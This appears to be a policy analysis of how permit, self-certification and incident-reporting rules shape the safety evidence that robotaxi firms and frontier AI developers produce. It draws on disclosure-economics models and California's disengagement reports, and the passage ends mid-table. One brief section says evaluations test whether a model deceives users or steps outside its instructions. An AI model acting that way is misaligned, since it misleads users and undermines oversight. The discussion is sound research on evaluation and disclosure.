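# How approval, self-certification and incident-reporting rules shape the safety evidence AI companies produce

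## What permits, self-certification and post-market surveillance ask of a company

The company that makes a new technology usually produces most of the evidence used to regulate its safety. Drug firms pay for trials of their own drugs, carmakers crash-test their own cars, and AI developers test their own models. Regulators rarely have the staff or access to repeat this work, so they write rules about it, which fall into three broad kinds. Under an approval regime (also called a permit regime), a company may not test or sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Under self-certification, the company declares that its product meets the standard, and the regulator may check later. Post-market surveillance is the collection of data on failures and harm after a product is in use.

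Most industries are subject to a mix of these rules. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) presents an economic model of how firms test and launch risky products. It describes drug regulation as strict trials before launch with some surveillance afterwards, aircraft certification as lenient approval with some surveillance, and ordinary consumer products as nearly free of both. Automated driving is unusual because all three kinds of rule can apply to one vehicle at the same time. A company that runs robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) in San Francisco needs state permits, certifies its vehicles under federal law and files crash reports with a federal agency.

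### When evidence must exist, who judges it and who sees it

In an approval regime, a company must have its evidence before the product is used on roads or patients, and an official decides whether it is enough. The wait varies widely. Henry and colleagues give an average of twelve years from pre-clinical testing to US approval for drugs and three to seven years for medical devices, while the Federal Aviation Administration authorised the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests.

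California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) runs an approval regime for automated vehicles under *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which it revised in April 2026. Officials have ten business days to tell an applicant whether its paperwork is complete. They then review the substance, sometimes with outside experts, and must refuse an application that remains deficient after the company has had a fair chance to fix it. The company has to describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It must also submit a second copy with its trade secrets redacted and a justification for the redactions. State public-records law may make that copy available to anyone who asks.

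Manufacturers ordinarily don't need a permit of this kind to sell new cars in the United States. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection, and then starts selling it. The company decides how much testing it needs to support that certification. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), may later test a car or ask for records, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must recall the vehicles. Until one of these things happens, the company can keep its test results private.

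Approval and self-certification overlap when an official approves an application that includes the company's own declarations. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer applying for permission to offer automated vehicles to the public must certify that the vehicles comply with the federal standards. It must also certify that it has tested them and "is satisfied" that they are safe for public roads.

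Post-market surveillance collects evidence from ordinary use, so that evidence cannot exist before release. The regulator lists the kinds of event that companies must report, monitors the reports and decides when a pattern deserves an investigation, but nobody declares the evidence sufficient. Who can see the reports depends on the rule. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the federal crash-reporting order for vehicles with automation, the agency treats reports as public by default. Companies may ask it to withhold three items: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was inside the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash.

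### Liability

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, applies alongside all three regimes. A crash victim can sue a company whether or not it held a permit or filed its reports on time. To get a California permit for testing on public roads, a company must prove, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance, that it can pay five million dollars in damages.

Henry and colleagues divide the field slightly differently, into liability, withdrawal (the power to order an unsafe product off the market) and authorisation. In their comparison, liability is important for ordinary products and aircraft but rare for drugs. They also stress that liability influences earlier decisions, because a firm that expects to pay for harm weighs that cost when deciding whether to launch a product and when to withdraw it.

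Under the US doctrine of preemption, federal approval of a product can protect its manufacturer from liability under state law. The Supreme Court accepted this defense for a medical device in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) but rejected it for a drug and its label in Wyeth v. Levine (2009).

Liability gives a company a reason to find faults early, without prescribing any test or form. It may also give the company a reason to write less down, since a plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal records in court.

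### Levels of automation and stages of permission

The rules that apply to a car depend on how much of the driving it does. Regulators measure this with a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued in January 2014.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drives with the system's help |
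| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some circumstances | Supervises continuously |
| 3 | Does all the driving in some circumstances | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within a limited domain | Rides as a passenger inside that domain |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most in law, and SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a short summary of the original scale, identifies it as a key distinction. Level 2 is driver assistance. At Levels 3 to 5 the system performs the complete driving task, as defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and the vehicle counts as automated. California's permits apply only from Level 3 upwards. They cover a vehicle if it is capable of that level or if its maker designed it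 with that goal, so the company's description of its own product helps to determine which evidence it must produce. The DMV may check that description against demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage.

California grants permission for self-driving vehicles in stages. A testing permit lets a company try out its vehicles on public roads with a trained test driver in the driver's seat or, under a separate permit for Levels 4 and 5, without one. A company that holds only testing permits may carry members of the public but may not charge them. A deployment permit lets a company operate outside a testing programme, which in practice means offering rides or vehicles to the public. For vehicles of ordinary size, a company must complete 50,000 miles with a test driver before any driverless testing, so the rule sets both the minimum amount of evidence and the stage by which the company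 must have it.

### Generated, recorded, reported, published

Arguments about safety data often conflate four steps that happen at different times and involve different parties. A company generates evidence when it runs a test or when its product operates on the road. It records the evidence by saving it in a form that someone could examine later. It reports the evidence by sending that record to a regulator. Either the regulator or the company can then publish the record by making it available to outsiders.

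A rule can apply to one step and not the others. The California DMV governs how evidence is generated by requiring manufacturers to test under controlled conditions before they use public roads. Its data-recorder rule covers recording. A vehicle must preserve at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision, and the data must be kept for three years but go to the department only on request. The safety-case requirement covers part of reporting. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that it wants an account of how the evidence supports the argument, not the whole body of evidence, which "may be highly technical and voluminous". Companies can also go straight from recording to publication, for example by posting a favourable study on their website without going through a regulator.

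Information lost at an early step is hard to recover later, because a regulator cannot obtain logs that nobody kept. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that data from a system in use are never direct observations of what it can do, because someone has already chosen which events to log, how to define them and how to treat missing information. The developer or operator often makes these choices, and it holds the fullest records and may also have an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues ask for openness about the choices rather than rejecting company data, since in many cases nobody else has the access to do a technically sound evaluation.

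### A robotaxi brakes for a shadow

Suppose a Level 4 robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour) on a California road with a posted limit of 35. When it reaches the shadow of an overpass, the software brakes at 6 metres per second squared for one second, slowing the car to about 20 miles per hour before it drives on. There is no collision or injury. The car's computers now hold evidence of a fault, and the legal status of the trip determines what happens to that evidence.

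If the car is running under a testing permit, the company must report the stop. The California DMV counts a braking event when the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road posted at 35 miles per hour or more. This stop meets all of these criteria. The company enters the time, the place, the severity of the braking and the type of object that the system perceived, and files the report by the thirtieth of the following month. Because the form records what the system perceived, the company could truthfully enter an object on the road if the software took the shadow for debris, even though the form has a "no recognized object" option that seems to fit a shadow. An official reading the form would then have trouble telling whether the object was real.

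On a street posted at 25 miles per hour, the same stop is not a reportable braking event. Before the 2026 revision, California had no form for braking events, and reporting would have depended on whether there was a disengagement, meaning a switch from automated to manual driving because the system failed or safety required it.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, says the duty to report braking events covers only vehicles with a testing permit. A company with a deployment permit therefore doesn't have to report that its car braked for a shadow while carrying a paying passenger. If the car had braked for the same shadow during the year before the company applied for deployment, the event would have gone into the company's California DMV application file.

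Under self-certification, the company decides how to respond to a needless stop. The certificate concerns whether the vehicle met the federal standards, and one needless stop does not reopen that question. Engineers may log the event, study it and send out a software fix, or do none of these. If such stops amount to a safety defect, however, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles.

The stop doesn't enter the federal crash database either, because NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact. If an inattentive driver then runs into the back of the robotaxi, the company still doesn't have to file a report as long as the damage is under $1,000 and no one is hurt. Above $1,000, it must file by the fifteenth of the following month. If an airbag inflates, an ambulance takes someone to hospital or a vehicle needs a tow, it must file within five days. If the following driver instead swerves and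 hits a parked van, the robotaxi still counts as involved in the crash if its braking contributed, or if someone alleges that it did. Even then, the public entry may omit the shadow, because the company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential.

Liability works the same way. Nobody has a loss to claim for if the car only stops, but somebody may if the driver behind hits its bumper. The software makes the same error in both cases, so whether that error ends up in a federal database, and perhaps in court, depends on what the driver behind does.

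### Terms for frontier AI

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for who counts, such as the computing power used in training or the company's revenue.

The nearest counterpart to a road test for an AI model is the model evaluation, in which the developer, or an outside group with access, gives the model a set of tasks and scores what it does. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in software. Others examine conduct, such as whether the model deceives its user or steps outside its instructions when it has the chance. Unless a rule or contract requires otherwise, the developer chooses the tasks, which version of the model to test and how thoroughly to probe it.

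A system card is a document that a developer publishes, usually around the day a model is released, to report the model's tests and known risks. If a card doesn't mention a danger, a reader cannot tell from the card alone whether the developer didn't test for it, tested but kept no record, or kept a record and left it out.

Surveillance after release is harder to picture for an AI model than for a car. A collision causes visible damage and often has a witness or a police report, but when a model gives a user dangerous instructions, the only record may be in the developer's own logs.

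## How the rules change what a company chooses to test

If a system card omits a danger, a suspicious reader may infer that the developer's result was bad, since a developer with a reassuring result would have had good reason to publish it. Economists call the full version of this argument unraveling. If it always held, companies would publish their results voluntarily and regulators would not need disclosure rules.

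### The unraveling argument

The economist Sanford Grossman applied the argument to product quality in 1981. In a simple example, five firms sell products that do an expected harm of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to their buyers. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five figures but not which belongs to whom. If every firm stays silent, buyers assume the average, 0.4. The firms at 0 and 0.2 lose sales because buyers overestimate their products' harm, so they publish their figures. The average among the silent firms is now 0.6, so the firm at 0.4 publishes too. That raises the average to 0.7, and the firm at 0.6 publishes as well. Only the firm at 0.8 is still silent, so buyers can infer its figure.

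The argument that firms will disclose their results one after another requires buyers to know that every firm has a result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) drops that condition. In its model, a firm has to pay to find out how harmful its product is, and outsiders can't see whether it has paid. A silent firm may have a bad result, or it may never have tested. Because untested products are of average risk, buyers don't assume the worst about silent firms, so firms with bad results can stay silent and the chain of disclosures stops before it reaches them.

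A laboratory experiment suggests that a company with a good general reputation may be less likely to disclose a bad test result. In *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026), people receiving information from a sender also saw a public signal correlated with what the sender knew. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less and receivers thought better of those who stayed silent. Receivers could even end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest when the signal was informative enough to change their beliefs but too noisy to replace the missing disclosure.

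### What a duty to disclose does to testing

Polinsky and Shavell's main point is that making firms publish everything they find, the obvious remedy when firms hide bad results, also gives them less reason to look for them.

Their model starts with a firm that doesn't know how much harm, h, its product will do to a buyer. It knows only the possible values of h and their probabilities. It can learn the true value by running a test at a cost k, which differs from firm to firm. Buyers subtract the harm they expect from the product's value to them, so a firm sells less, and at a lower price, when its product looks dangerous. The firm earns a profit of π(h) when buyers believe the harm is h.

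Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish h, and it earns π(h). If a firm publishes nothing, buyers correctly infer that it hasn't tested, assume the average harm E(h), and leave it with a profit of π(E(h)). Before it tests, the firm doesn't know which h it will find, so it compares the average of the possible profits with the profit from not testing. The value of the test is

E(π(h)) − π(E(h)).

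This value is positive because a firm that knows h can adjust its price. If it changed the price just enough to keep its sales constant, it would earn the same on average as an untested firm, and it earns more by choosing the best price for each h. A firm tests if k is no greater than this value.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model of voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes a test result only if it shows less harm than buyers expect from a firm that discloses nothing. Apart from the cost of the test, a firm that gets a worse result and stays silent earns the same profit as if it had never tested, while a firm that publishes a better result earns more.

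Voluntary disclosure also makes testing more attractive as a way to escape suspicion. Buyers know that some silent firms are hiding bad results, so they expect more than average harm from all silent firms. An honest firm that never tested faces the same suspicion and can escape it only by testing and getting a good result. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarises a related effect in a 2009 model by the economist Emeric Henry, in which a party whose research is hidden may do extra research to counter the suspicion that it discloses selectively.

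### One product, two disclosure rules

A small example gives an idea of how large the effect can be. Production is free, and buyers' valuations of the product are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The harm is equally likely to be 0 or 0.8. The cost of a test is spread evenly across firms from 0 to 0.2.

If buyers expect harm h, everyone who values the product at p + h or more will buy it at price p, which is a share 1 − p − h of all buyers. The firm earns p(1 − p − h), which is highest when p = (1 − h)/2 and gives a profit of π(h) = (1 − h)²/4. Profit is 0.25 for a product that buyers know is safe, 0.01 for one they know is harmful, and 0.09 for an untested product with an expected harm of 0.4.

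Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns either 0.25 or 0.01, an average of 0.13. A firm that doesn't test earns 0.09, so the test is worth 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04, and 20% of firms can test for less than that. Half of these firms publish a safe result and half publish a harmful one.

Under voluntary disclosure, the value of a test depends on how much harm buyers expect from a silent firm. That expectation depends on the share of firms that test, t. The silent group contains the untested firms, a share 1 − t with an average harm of 0.4, and the firms that found a harm of 0.8, a share t/2. The average harm in the group is therefore 0.4/(1 − t/2). A test raises a firm's profit only when it finds the product safe, which happens half the time, and the gain is then 0.25 minus the profit of a silent firm. Buyers' expectations and the share of firms testing are consistent with each other when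 t is 48.6% and buyers expect a harm of 0.53 from a silent firm. A test is then worth 0.097 on average, more than twice its value under mandatory disclosure.

About 49% of firms test when they are allowed to hide the result, compared with 20% when they are not. But when hiding is allowed, the 24% of firms that publish all report good news, and another 24% sell a product they know is harmful. Nearly half of all the harm to buyers in this market comes from products whose makers already knew they were harmful.

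The extra testing under voluntary disclosure can cost more than it is worth. Before testing costs, buyers' total gains from the products, net of harm, are 0.154 per firm under voluntary disclosure and 0.147 under mandatory disclosure. After subtracting those costs, mandatory disclosure does better, at 0.143 compared with 0.131 for voluntary disclosure.

Polinsky and Shavell construct some examples in which mandatory disclosure is better and others in which voluntary disclosure is. In one, where the greater of two harms has a 20% chance, the same firms test under both rules, so mandatory disclosure is better because buyers learn more (0.79 against 0.70 on their measure of welfare). When they raise that chance to 75%, no firm tests under mandatory disclosure but half do under voluntary disclosure, which produces higher welfare (0.163 against 0.150). They found no simple condition that separates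 the two kinds of case. The theory therefore gives a reason to check how a disclosure duty affects testing, but no general argument against such duties.

In all these examples the buyer is the person who gets hurt, and buyers avoid products that look dangerous. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi isn't the company's customer. If riders care only about their own safety, a published risk to pedestrians won't reduce bookings, and the company has little commercial reason to test for it under either disclosure rule.

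### Catching firms that hide results

A duty to disclose works only if somebody can find out that a firm has a test result. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least sometimes, because it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. They assume that a private auditor cannot, so an untested firm in their model has no way to prove that it is untested.

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) studies a firm that may hide its findings but risks detection and a fine. Stricter enforcement reduces selective disclosure, which is publishing good results and withholding bad ones, but it also makes the firm search less for information. The example above can show the same trade-off. Suppose firms must disclose their results but hide the bad ones, and an investigator exposes half of these hidden results before anyone buys, with no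 fine for the firms.

| Rule | Firms that test | Safe result public | Harmful result public | Harmful result hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory, every hidden result exposed | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Mandatory, half of hidden results exposed | 35.2% | 17.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Voluntary | 48.6% | 24.3% | 0% | 24.3% |

The public sees the most results, 26.4%, when enforcement is imperfect. It sees almost as many harmful results as under perfect enforcement, because more firms test in the hope of good results and some of those that hide harmful ones get caught. But half of the harmful results that firms find stay hidden.

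The outcome changes if outsiders can see that a test took place, even if they can't see the result. Buyers would then take silence from a firm that had tested as proof of a harm of 0.8. The firm would gain nothing by hiding the result, and the share of firms that test would fall back to 20%. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* cites a general result by Gentzkow and Kamenica that disclosure requirements make no difference to the outcome when evidence is gathered openly and a firm can prove whatever it finds. A public register of tests could therefore achieve much of what a disclosure duty does, and it would discourage testing in the same way.

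### Rivals who learn from the result

Polinsky and Shavell also assume that each firm makes a different product with its own independent risk, so a firm can't learn about its own product's risk from another firm's test. That assumption doesn't hold for robotaxi companies that buy the same sensor. A published fault in the sensor would hurt all of them, and a company could wait for a competitor to pay for the test.

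In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) cites a 2026 *Economics Letters* article by Tim Friehe and Elisabeth Schulte as work on how the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure shapes the tests firms run. The article deals with correlated risks, and its title also lists observability and product liability as factors in that choice.

Some evidence suggests that firms respond strongly to bad news about their competitors. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration ended a reporting exemption for some medical devices and released six million previously withheld reports of adverse events. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that the rate of innovation in the affected markets fell by 17%. Most of the fall came from firms reacting to information about rivals' products, and less came from firms losing the ability to keep their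 own reports private. Innovation isn't the same as safety testing, so this doesn't confirm Polinsky and Shavell's prediction, but it suggests that a model of one firm at a time misses an important effect of disclosure.

Ding's own model concerns whether frontier AI developers publish evidence that their systems have dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in widely used software. Publishing a warning lets defenders protect themselves. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. The laboratories with the biggest lead have the most to lose from this, so they publish less often, and a regulator who relied on voluntary warnings would miss more of the evidence they hold. In one of Ding's numerical illustrations, 18% of advanced laboratories that hold such evidence publish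 it, compared with 28% of the others.

### Liability for harm

The results so far assume that the firm pays nothing when its product hurts someone. Liability changes these results, and how much depends on the legal standard.

Under negligence, a firm pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms take the required care, so they never pay. Buyers still bear the harm, and comparing the two disclosure rules gives the same result as before.

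Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers know they will be fully compensated, so they don't need the test result, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to test, because it wants to know its future costs. The value of a test is again E(π(h)) − π(E(h)), but h is now a cost to the firm instead of the buyer. In the example, 20% of firms test under either disclosure rule. A firm charges 0.50 if it finds its product safe, 0.90 if it finds it harmful and 0.70 if it hasn't tested. The higher price means fewer people buy the harmful product, so the test result affects purchases even if the firm never publishes it.

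This equivalence requires full compensation, which is hard to guarantee because a company may go bankrupt or a victim may be unable to show what caused the injury. California requires a company to prove it can pay five million dollars in damages before it gets a testing permit. That amount would cover many crashes but not a long series of serious ones. Friehe and Schulte, in *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, consider liability together with regulatory approval. They find that a firm may test too little if it isn't fully liable, and may test too much under either full or limited liability.

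In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee looks at strict liability for harm that nobody could have known about until the first customers suffered it. The seller has a reason to over-test in secret, so that it can drop or repair a harmful product before the public detects the problem. It also has a reason to under-test, because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result.

Test results are also useful to buyers who can protect themselves, for example by driving slowly in snow if a car tends to skid. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a strictly liable firm would then want to disclose even bad results, because it gains when buyers take the right precautions. The firm pays for accidents, and it also loses sales if the product is burdensome to use safely.

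### Requiring the test as well as the disclosure

A regulator can avoid the trade-off by requiring firms to run the test as well as publish the result, so that a firm can no longer protect itself by not testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could control testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so.

A regulator deciding whether to require testing would need to know how much it costs. Polinsky and Shavell show that with a straight-line demand curve, as in the example, a firm under mandatory disclosure captures exactly half of a test's value to society. A test worth 0.04 to the firm is therefore worth 0.08 to society, but the average firm would have to spend 0.10 on it. Requiring every firm to test and publish would reduce total welfare to 0.095, lower than under either disclosure rule alone. The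 calculation would change if the product could also hurt bystanders, because a test that prevented such harm would be worth more than 0.08. Either way, the regulator has to compare a benefit it can only estimate with a cost the firm knows better.

A regulator would also have to know which test to ask for. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of how limited such requirements tend to be. American bicycle makers must show that the brakes work for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider, and they needn't test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they needn't measure how toxic the smoke is. A manufacturer that meets the requirement has the same incentives as before for everything the requirement doesn't cover.

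The California DMV's rules for automated vehicles leave more of the choice to the company, which must meet a minimum mileage but otherwise decides which risks its safety case covers and what evidence supports it. The department therefore needs enough expertise to notice when an important test is missing. For AI developers, Ding suggests that, in addition to public warnings, an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential logs of mandatory evaluations, so that someone can compare what a developer found with what it chose to publish.

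### When a company stops testing

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a single test gives the company a definite answer. Most real testing happens in stages, and after each result the company decides whether to test again, launch the product or give up. Henry and colleagues model that sequence of decisions.

They summarize the evidence as a single number, the probability that the product is good given all the results so far. Testing continues while this probability stays between two thresholds. If it falls to the lowest acceptable level, the company abandons the project. If it rises to the launch threshold, the product goes on sale. Ordinary use then provides more evidence, and if the probability drops to a third threshold, the product comes off the market.

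Society would set all three thresholds by weighing the benefit of a good product against the damage from a bad one. In this model, an unregulated company earns the same from a good or a bad product, so it would launch immediately and never withdraw. Liability, withdrawal powers and authorisation change that decision in different ways.

Suppose a safe product passes a test 90% of the time, an unsafe one passes 30% of the time, and a company's product has even odds of being safe before testing. Each pass multiplies those odds by three, because a safe product is three times as likely to pass. One pass raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75% chance that the product is safe. A second raises them to 9:1, or 90%, and a third to 27:1, or just over 96%. A regulator who demands 90% confidence will therefore receive two passes, and one who demands 95% will receive three.

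The company will not run another test in either case. When the probability that the product is safe is 90%, a third test has a 16% chance of a fail, which would cut that probability to 56% and lose the company its approval. A pass would gain it nothing, since it already has permission. The approval standard therefore sets both the least and the most evidence that a company has reason to collect before launch. One in ten of the products approved after two passes is unsafe, and the company has no commercial reason to find out which.

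A failed test can push a company below the lower threshold, where it stops testing. If a safe product fails 10% of the time and an unsafe one 70%, failing the first test reduces the probability that the product is safe from 50% to 12.5%. The company would then need four passes in a row to reach 90%, and it has about a 9% chance of getting them. It will keep testing only if approval is worth many times the price of a test.

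These figures hold only if the regulator sees every test. Suppose a company can run the pair of tests up to ten times and submit only a pair with two passes, as drug companies have sometimes left failed trials unpublished. An unsafe product has a 9% chance of passing both tests in a given pair, but a 61% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. A safe product is almost certain to do so at least once. After seeing two passes, the regulator can then be only about 62% confident that the product is safe, instead of 90%.

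### How each kind of rule moves the thresholds

Henry and colleagues find that the best rule depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. A vaccine protects many people who never pay its manufacturer, while most of the benefit of an ordinary consumer product goes to its buyer and seller.

In their model, liability is a charge for every period that a bad product stays on the market. A company that captures the whole benefit of a good product will choose all three thresholds correctly if it must pay for all the damage from a bad one. If much of the benefit goes to others, full liability makes the company too cautious. The regulator could lower the charge until the company withdraws at the right point, but the company's gains and losses would then both be smaller than society's, while it still paid the full cost of testing. It would give up on promising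 products too soon, and it would also launch too soon because it would have less to gain from further information.

A company facing a regulator that can order withdrawal, rather than liability, will keep testing after results that would make a liable company give up, even if both rules remove the product at the same level of evidence. It pays no damages while the product is on sale, so the project is worth more to it. If testing is cheap enough, it will also launch later than a liable company would, because each additional passed test moves the evidence further from the level at which the regulator would remove the product, and so lengthens the product's expected time on the market.

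Under authorisation, the regulator sets the standards for launch and withdrawal, and the company decides only when to abandon the project. If the benefits to others are small, the company abandons it too late, because it profits from approval even when the product is bad. The regulator can discourage this by raising its standards, but in the model it does better to leave them at their ideal level and add liability. If the benefits to others are large, the company abandons the project too early, and the regulator should remove liability and lower both standards to keep the project going.

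The best combination of rules therefore never includes an approval standard stricter than the ideal one. Preemption of liability, the subject of the Riegel and Wyeth cases, is justified only for products with large benefits to others. Henry and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Covid-19 vaccines and find that it supports earlier approval and the legal indemnity that several governments promised manufacturers.

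The model is harder to apply to robotaxis. If automated driving prevents crashes, other road users benefit without paying the company, which is a reason for lenient permits and less liability. Faulty software, however, would harm those same road users. The model covers both possibilities, but a regulator has to quantify them before it has much evidence about either.

### Withdrawal and learning after release

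The case for lenient approval depends on catching mistakes afterwards. Suppose a product has a ten-year life, and society gains 1 unit each year a safe product is in use and loses 9 each year an unsafe one is. If nobody can withdraw it, launching breaks even at a 90% probability that it is safe. If regulators remove an unsafe product after one year, the break-even probability falls to 47%, so a product with even odds of being safe could go on sale untested. If removal takes five years, the break-even probability is 82%.

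Withdrawal is easiest when the company keeps control of the product. A robotaxi operator can ground its fleet, and an AI developer can stop serving a model from its own computers. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't recall the copies. Drugs fall in between. Henry and colleagues note that surveillance after approval is hard to carry out, which prevents regulators from ordering timely withdrawals. Withdrawal also doesn't undo harm that has already happened, so a product that could do its worst damage in the first week needs most of its evidence before release.

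The model also assumes that evidence from use has no direct cost and is visible to everyone. California requires companies to report needless braking only until deployment, so the state gets less information about this fault just as the number of paying passengers grows. Apart from the federal crash reports, learning after release depends on what the company records and whether it gains or loses by reporting an incident.

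Publicity about harm can slow learning. If early users hear of a danger and avoid the product, later users have fewer cases to learn from. Despite this conflict between early and later users, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Board (2026) show in *Breaking Bad News* that full transparency is best for all of them when people learn about the product only by seeing the harm it does to others.

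## Permit-based testing and California's disengagement reports

From 2014 to 2026, California required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements each year. The DMV published the reports, and journalists used them to rank the companies. In April 2026 the DMV replaced the yearly report with several narrower ones because it had decided that the count was a poor measure of safety.

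### From the first permits to the last report

California's legislature opened public roads to automated test vehicles in 2012, and the DMV wrote the first testing rules in 2014. A permit cost $150 a year for ten vehicles and twenty drivers (Autoblog, 2014), although a company also had to train its drivers and carry insurance. When the DMV released its first nine crash reports, eight of them about Google's cars, Government Technology's *California DMV Creates First Public Data Set on Driverless Car Crashes* described them as probably the first public data of this kind in the country.

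Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, drove 97% of the more than 600,000 miles that companies reported for 2016, with about 5,000 miles between disengagements, according to the robotics news site Robohub. Tesla reported very few test miles and roughly one disengagement every three miles. Robohub compared the companies on these figures but warned that most of Waymo's competitors had driven too little for their rates to mean anything.

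Even Waymo's rate was less precise than it looked. The Robot Report, a trade publication, calculated that the company averaged 5,596 miles between disengagements in 2017, up 9% from 5,128 the year before. The 2017 figure rests on only 63 disengagements, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 13%, which is more than the improvement. Waymo's best month had one disengagement in 30,517 miles. Even if the underlying rate had been constant all year, a month that good would occur in about three years out of ten.

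The DMV began to allow driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. As many as 58 companies have held permits to test with a driver, and 36 held one in June 2026. The final set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025, and California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives a total of more than nine million test miles. Nearly half of them, 4.192 million, were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's background paper. A year earlier, 12% of test miles were driverless (552,895 of 4,498,066), according to CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025).

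This shift made a single disengagement rate harder to interpret. In a car with a test driver, a disengagement usually records the driver's decision to take over. An empty car has nobody in it to make that decision, so the two kinds of miles shouldn't be combined in one rate. The reports were also slow to appear. A disengagement on 1 December 2024 became public on 20 February 2026, almost fifteen months later.

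### The driving that nobody had to report

Companies' disengagement reports left out everything that happened in simulation, on private roads and in other states. A company could find a fault on a test track in Arizona and fix it before testing in California, and the fault would not appear in its reports. That is a sensible way to develop a car, but the California figures therefore described only one stage of a company's testing. Waymo said in early 2018 that the DMV's reports no longer reflected its overall testing programme.

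The reports also excluded driver assistance, so Tesla could report no test miles for 2015 while its customers were using Autopilot.

The largest omission was driving under deployment permits, because companies no longer had to report a vehicle's disengagements once it moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. All companies together reported about 23 million test miles for the slightly longer period from December 2022 to November 2025. Even if Waymo had driven every one of those test miles, the reports would have left out about 38 million miles of its driving.

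Total test miles could therefore fall while automated driving grew. They halved in the year to November 2024, from a record 9,068,861. The total is a poor measure of activity on California's roads because it leaves out the growth of a service that was carrying passengers on more than a million trips a month by September 2025.

### Three versions of one definition

Under the old rule, an event counted as a disengagement only if the technology failed or if safety required someone to take over the car or, in a driverless car, deactivate the system.

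The DMV has described the same duty more broadly in two documents. Its February 2026 announcement refers to drivers taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern", and a driver may be concerned when nothing is wrong. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* goes further, describing the old duty as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

These versions differ on whether ordinary events must be reported. Suppose a test driver sees a cyclist wobble and takes the wheel, although the car had already begun to slow down. Under the wording of the rule, the company must decide whether safety required the takeover, which depends on what the car would have done next. Under the broadest version, the company reports the takeover either way. Only the broadest version covers a driver switching the system off to park for lunch.

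Waymo's filing for 2017 suggests that the company, the largest tester, did not use the broadest definition of a disengagement. It listed 63 disengagements: 19 unwanted manoeuvres, 16 perception problems, 13 hardware problems, 9 software problems, 5 wrong predictions of what other road users would do, and one reckless road user. None of these categories covers routine stops, such as switching the system off at the end of a shift, which test drivers must have done far more than 63 times over about 350,000 miles.

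According to The Robot Report's account of the 2023 filings, each company decided for itself what to count. In its example, a driver takes over because the system seems to be failing, and the company then simulates what the car would have done without the takeover. If the simulation shows that the car would have driven safely, one company may decide that safety didn't require the takeover and leave it out, while another reports every takeover of this kind. Both could defend their reading of the rule, but their published rates would measure different things.

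### How one car can have four disengagement rates

Invented numbers can illustrate how much these choices matter. Suppose a car meets ten risky-looking situations in every 10,000 miles of city driving and would mishandle one of them. On freeways, it meets only one such situation in every 10,000 miles, and would again mishandle one in ten. The company drives 100,000 test miles. Its drivers may take over in every risky-looking situation, and the company may count all of these takeovers or only those in which a simulation shows that the car would have made a mistake.

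| Where the car drives | What the company counts | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| City only | Every takeover | 100 | 1,000 |
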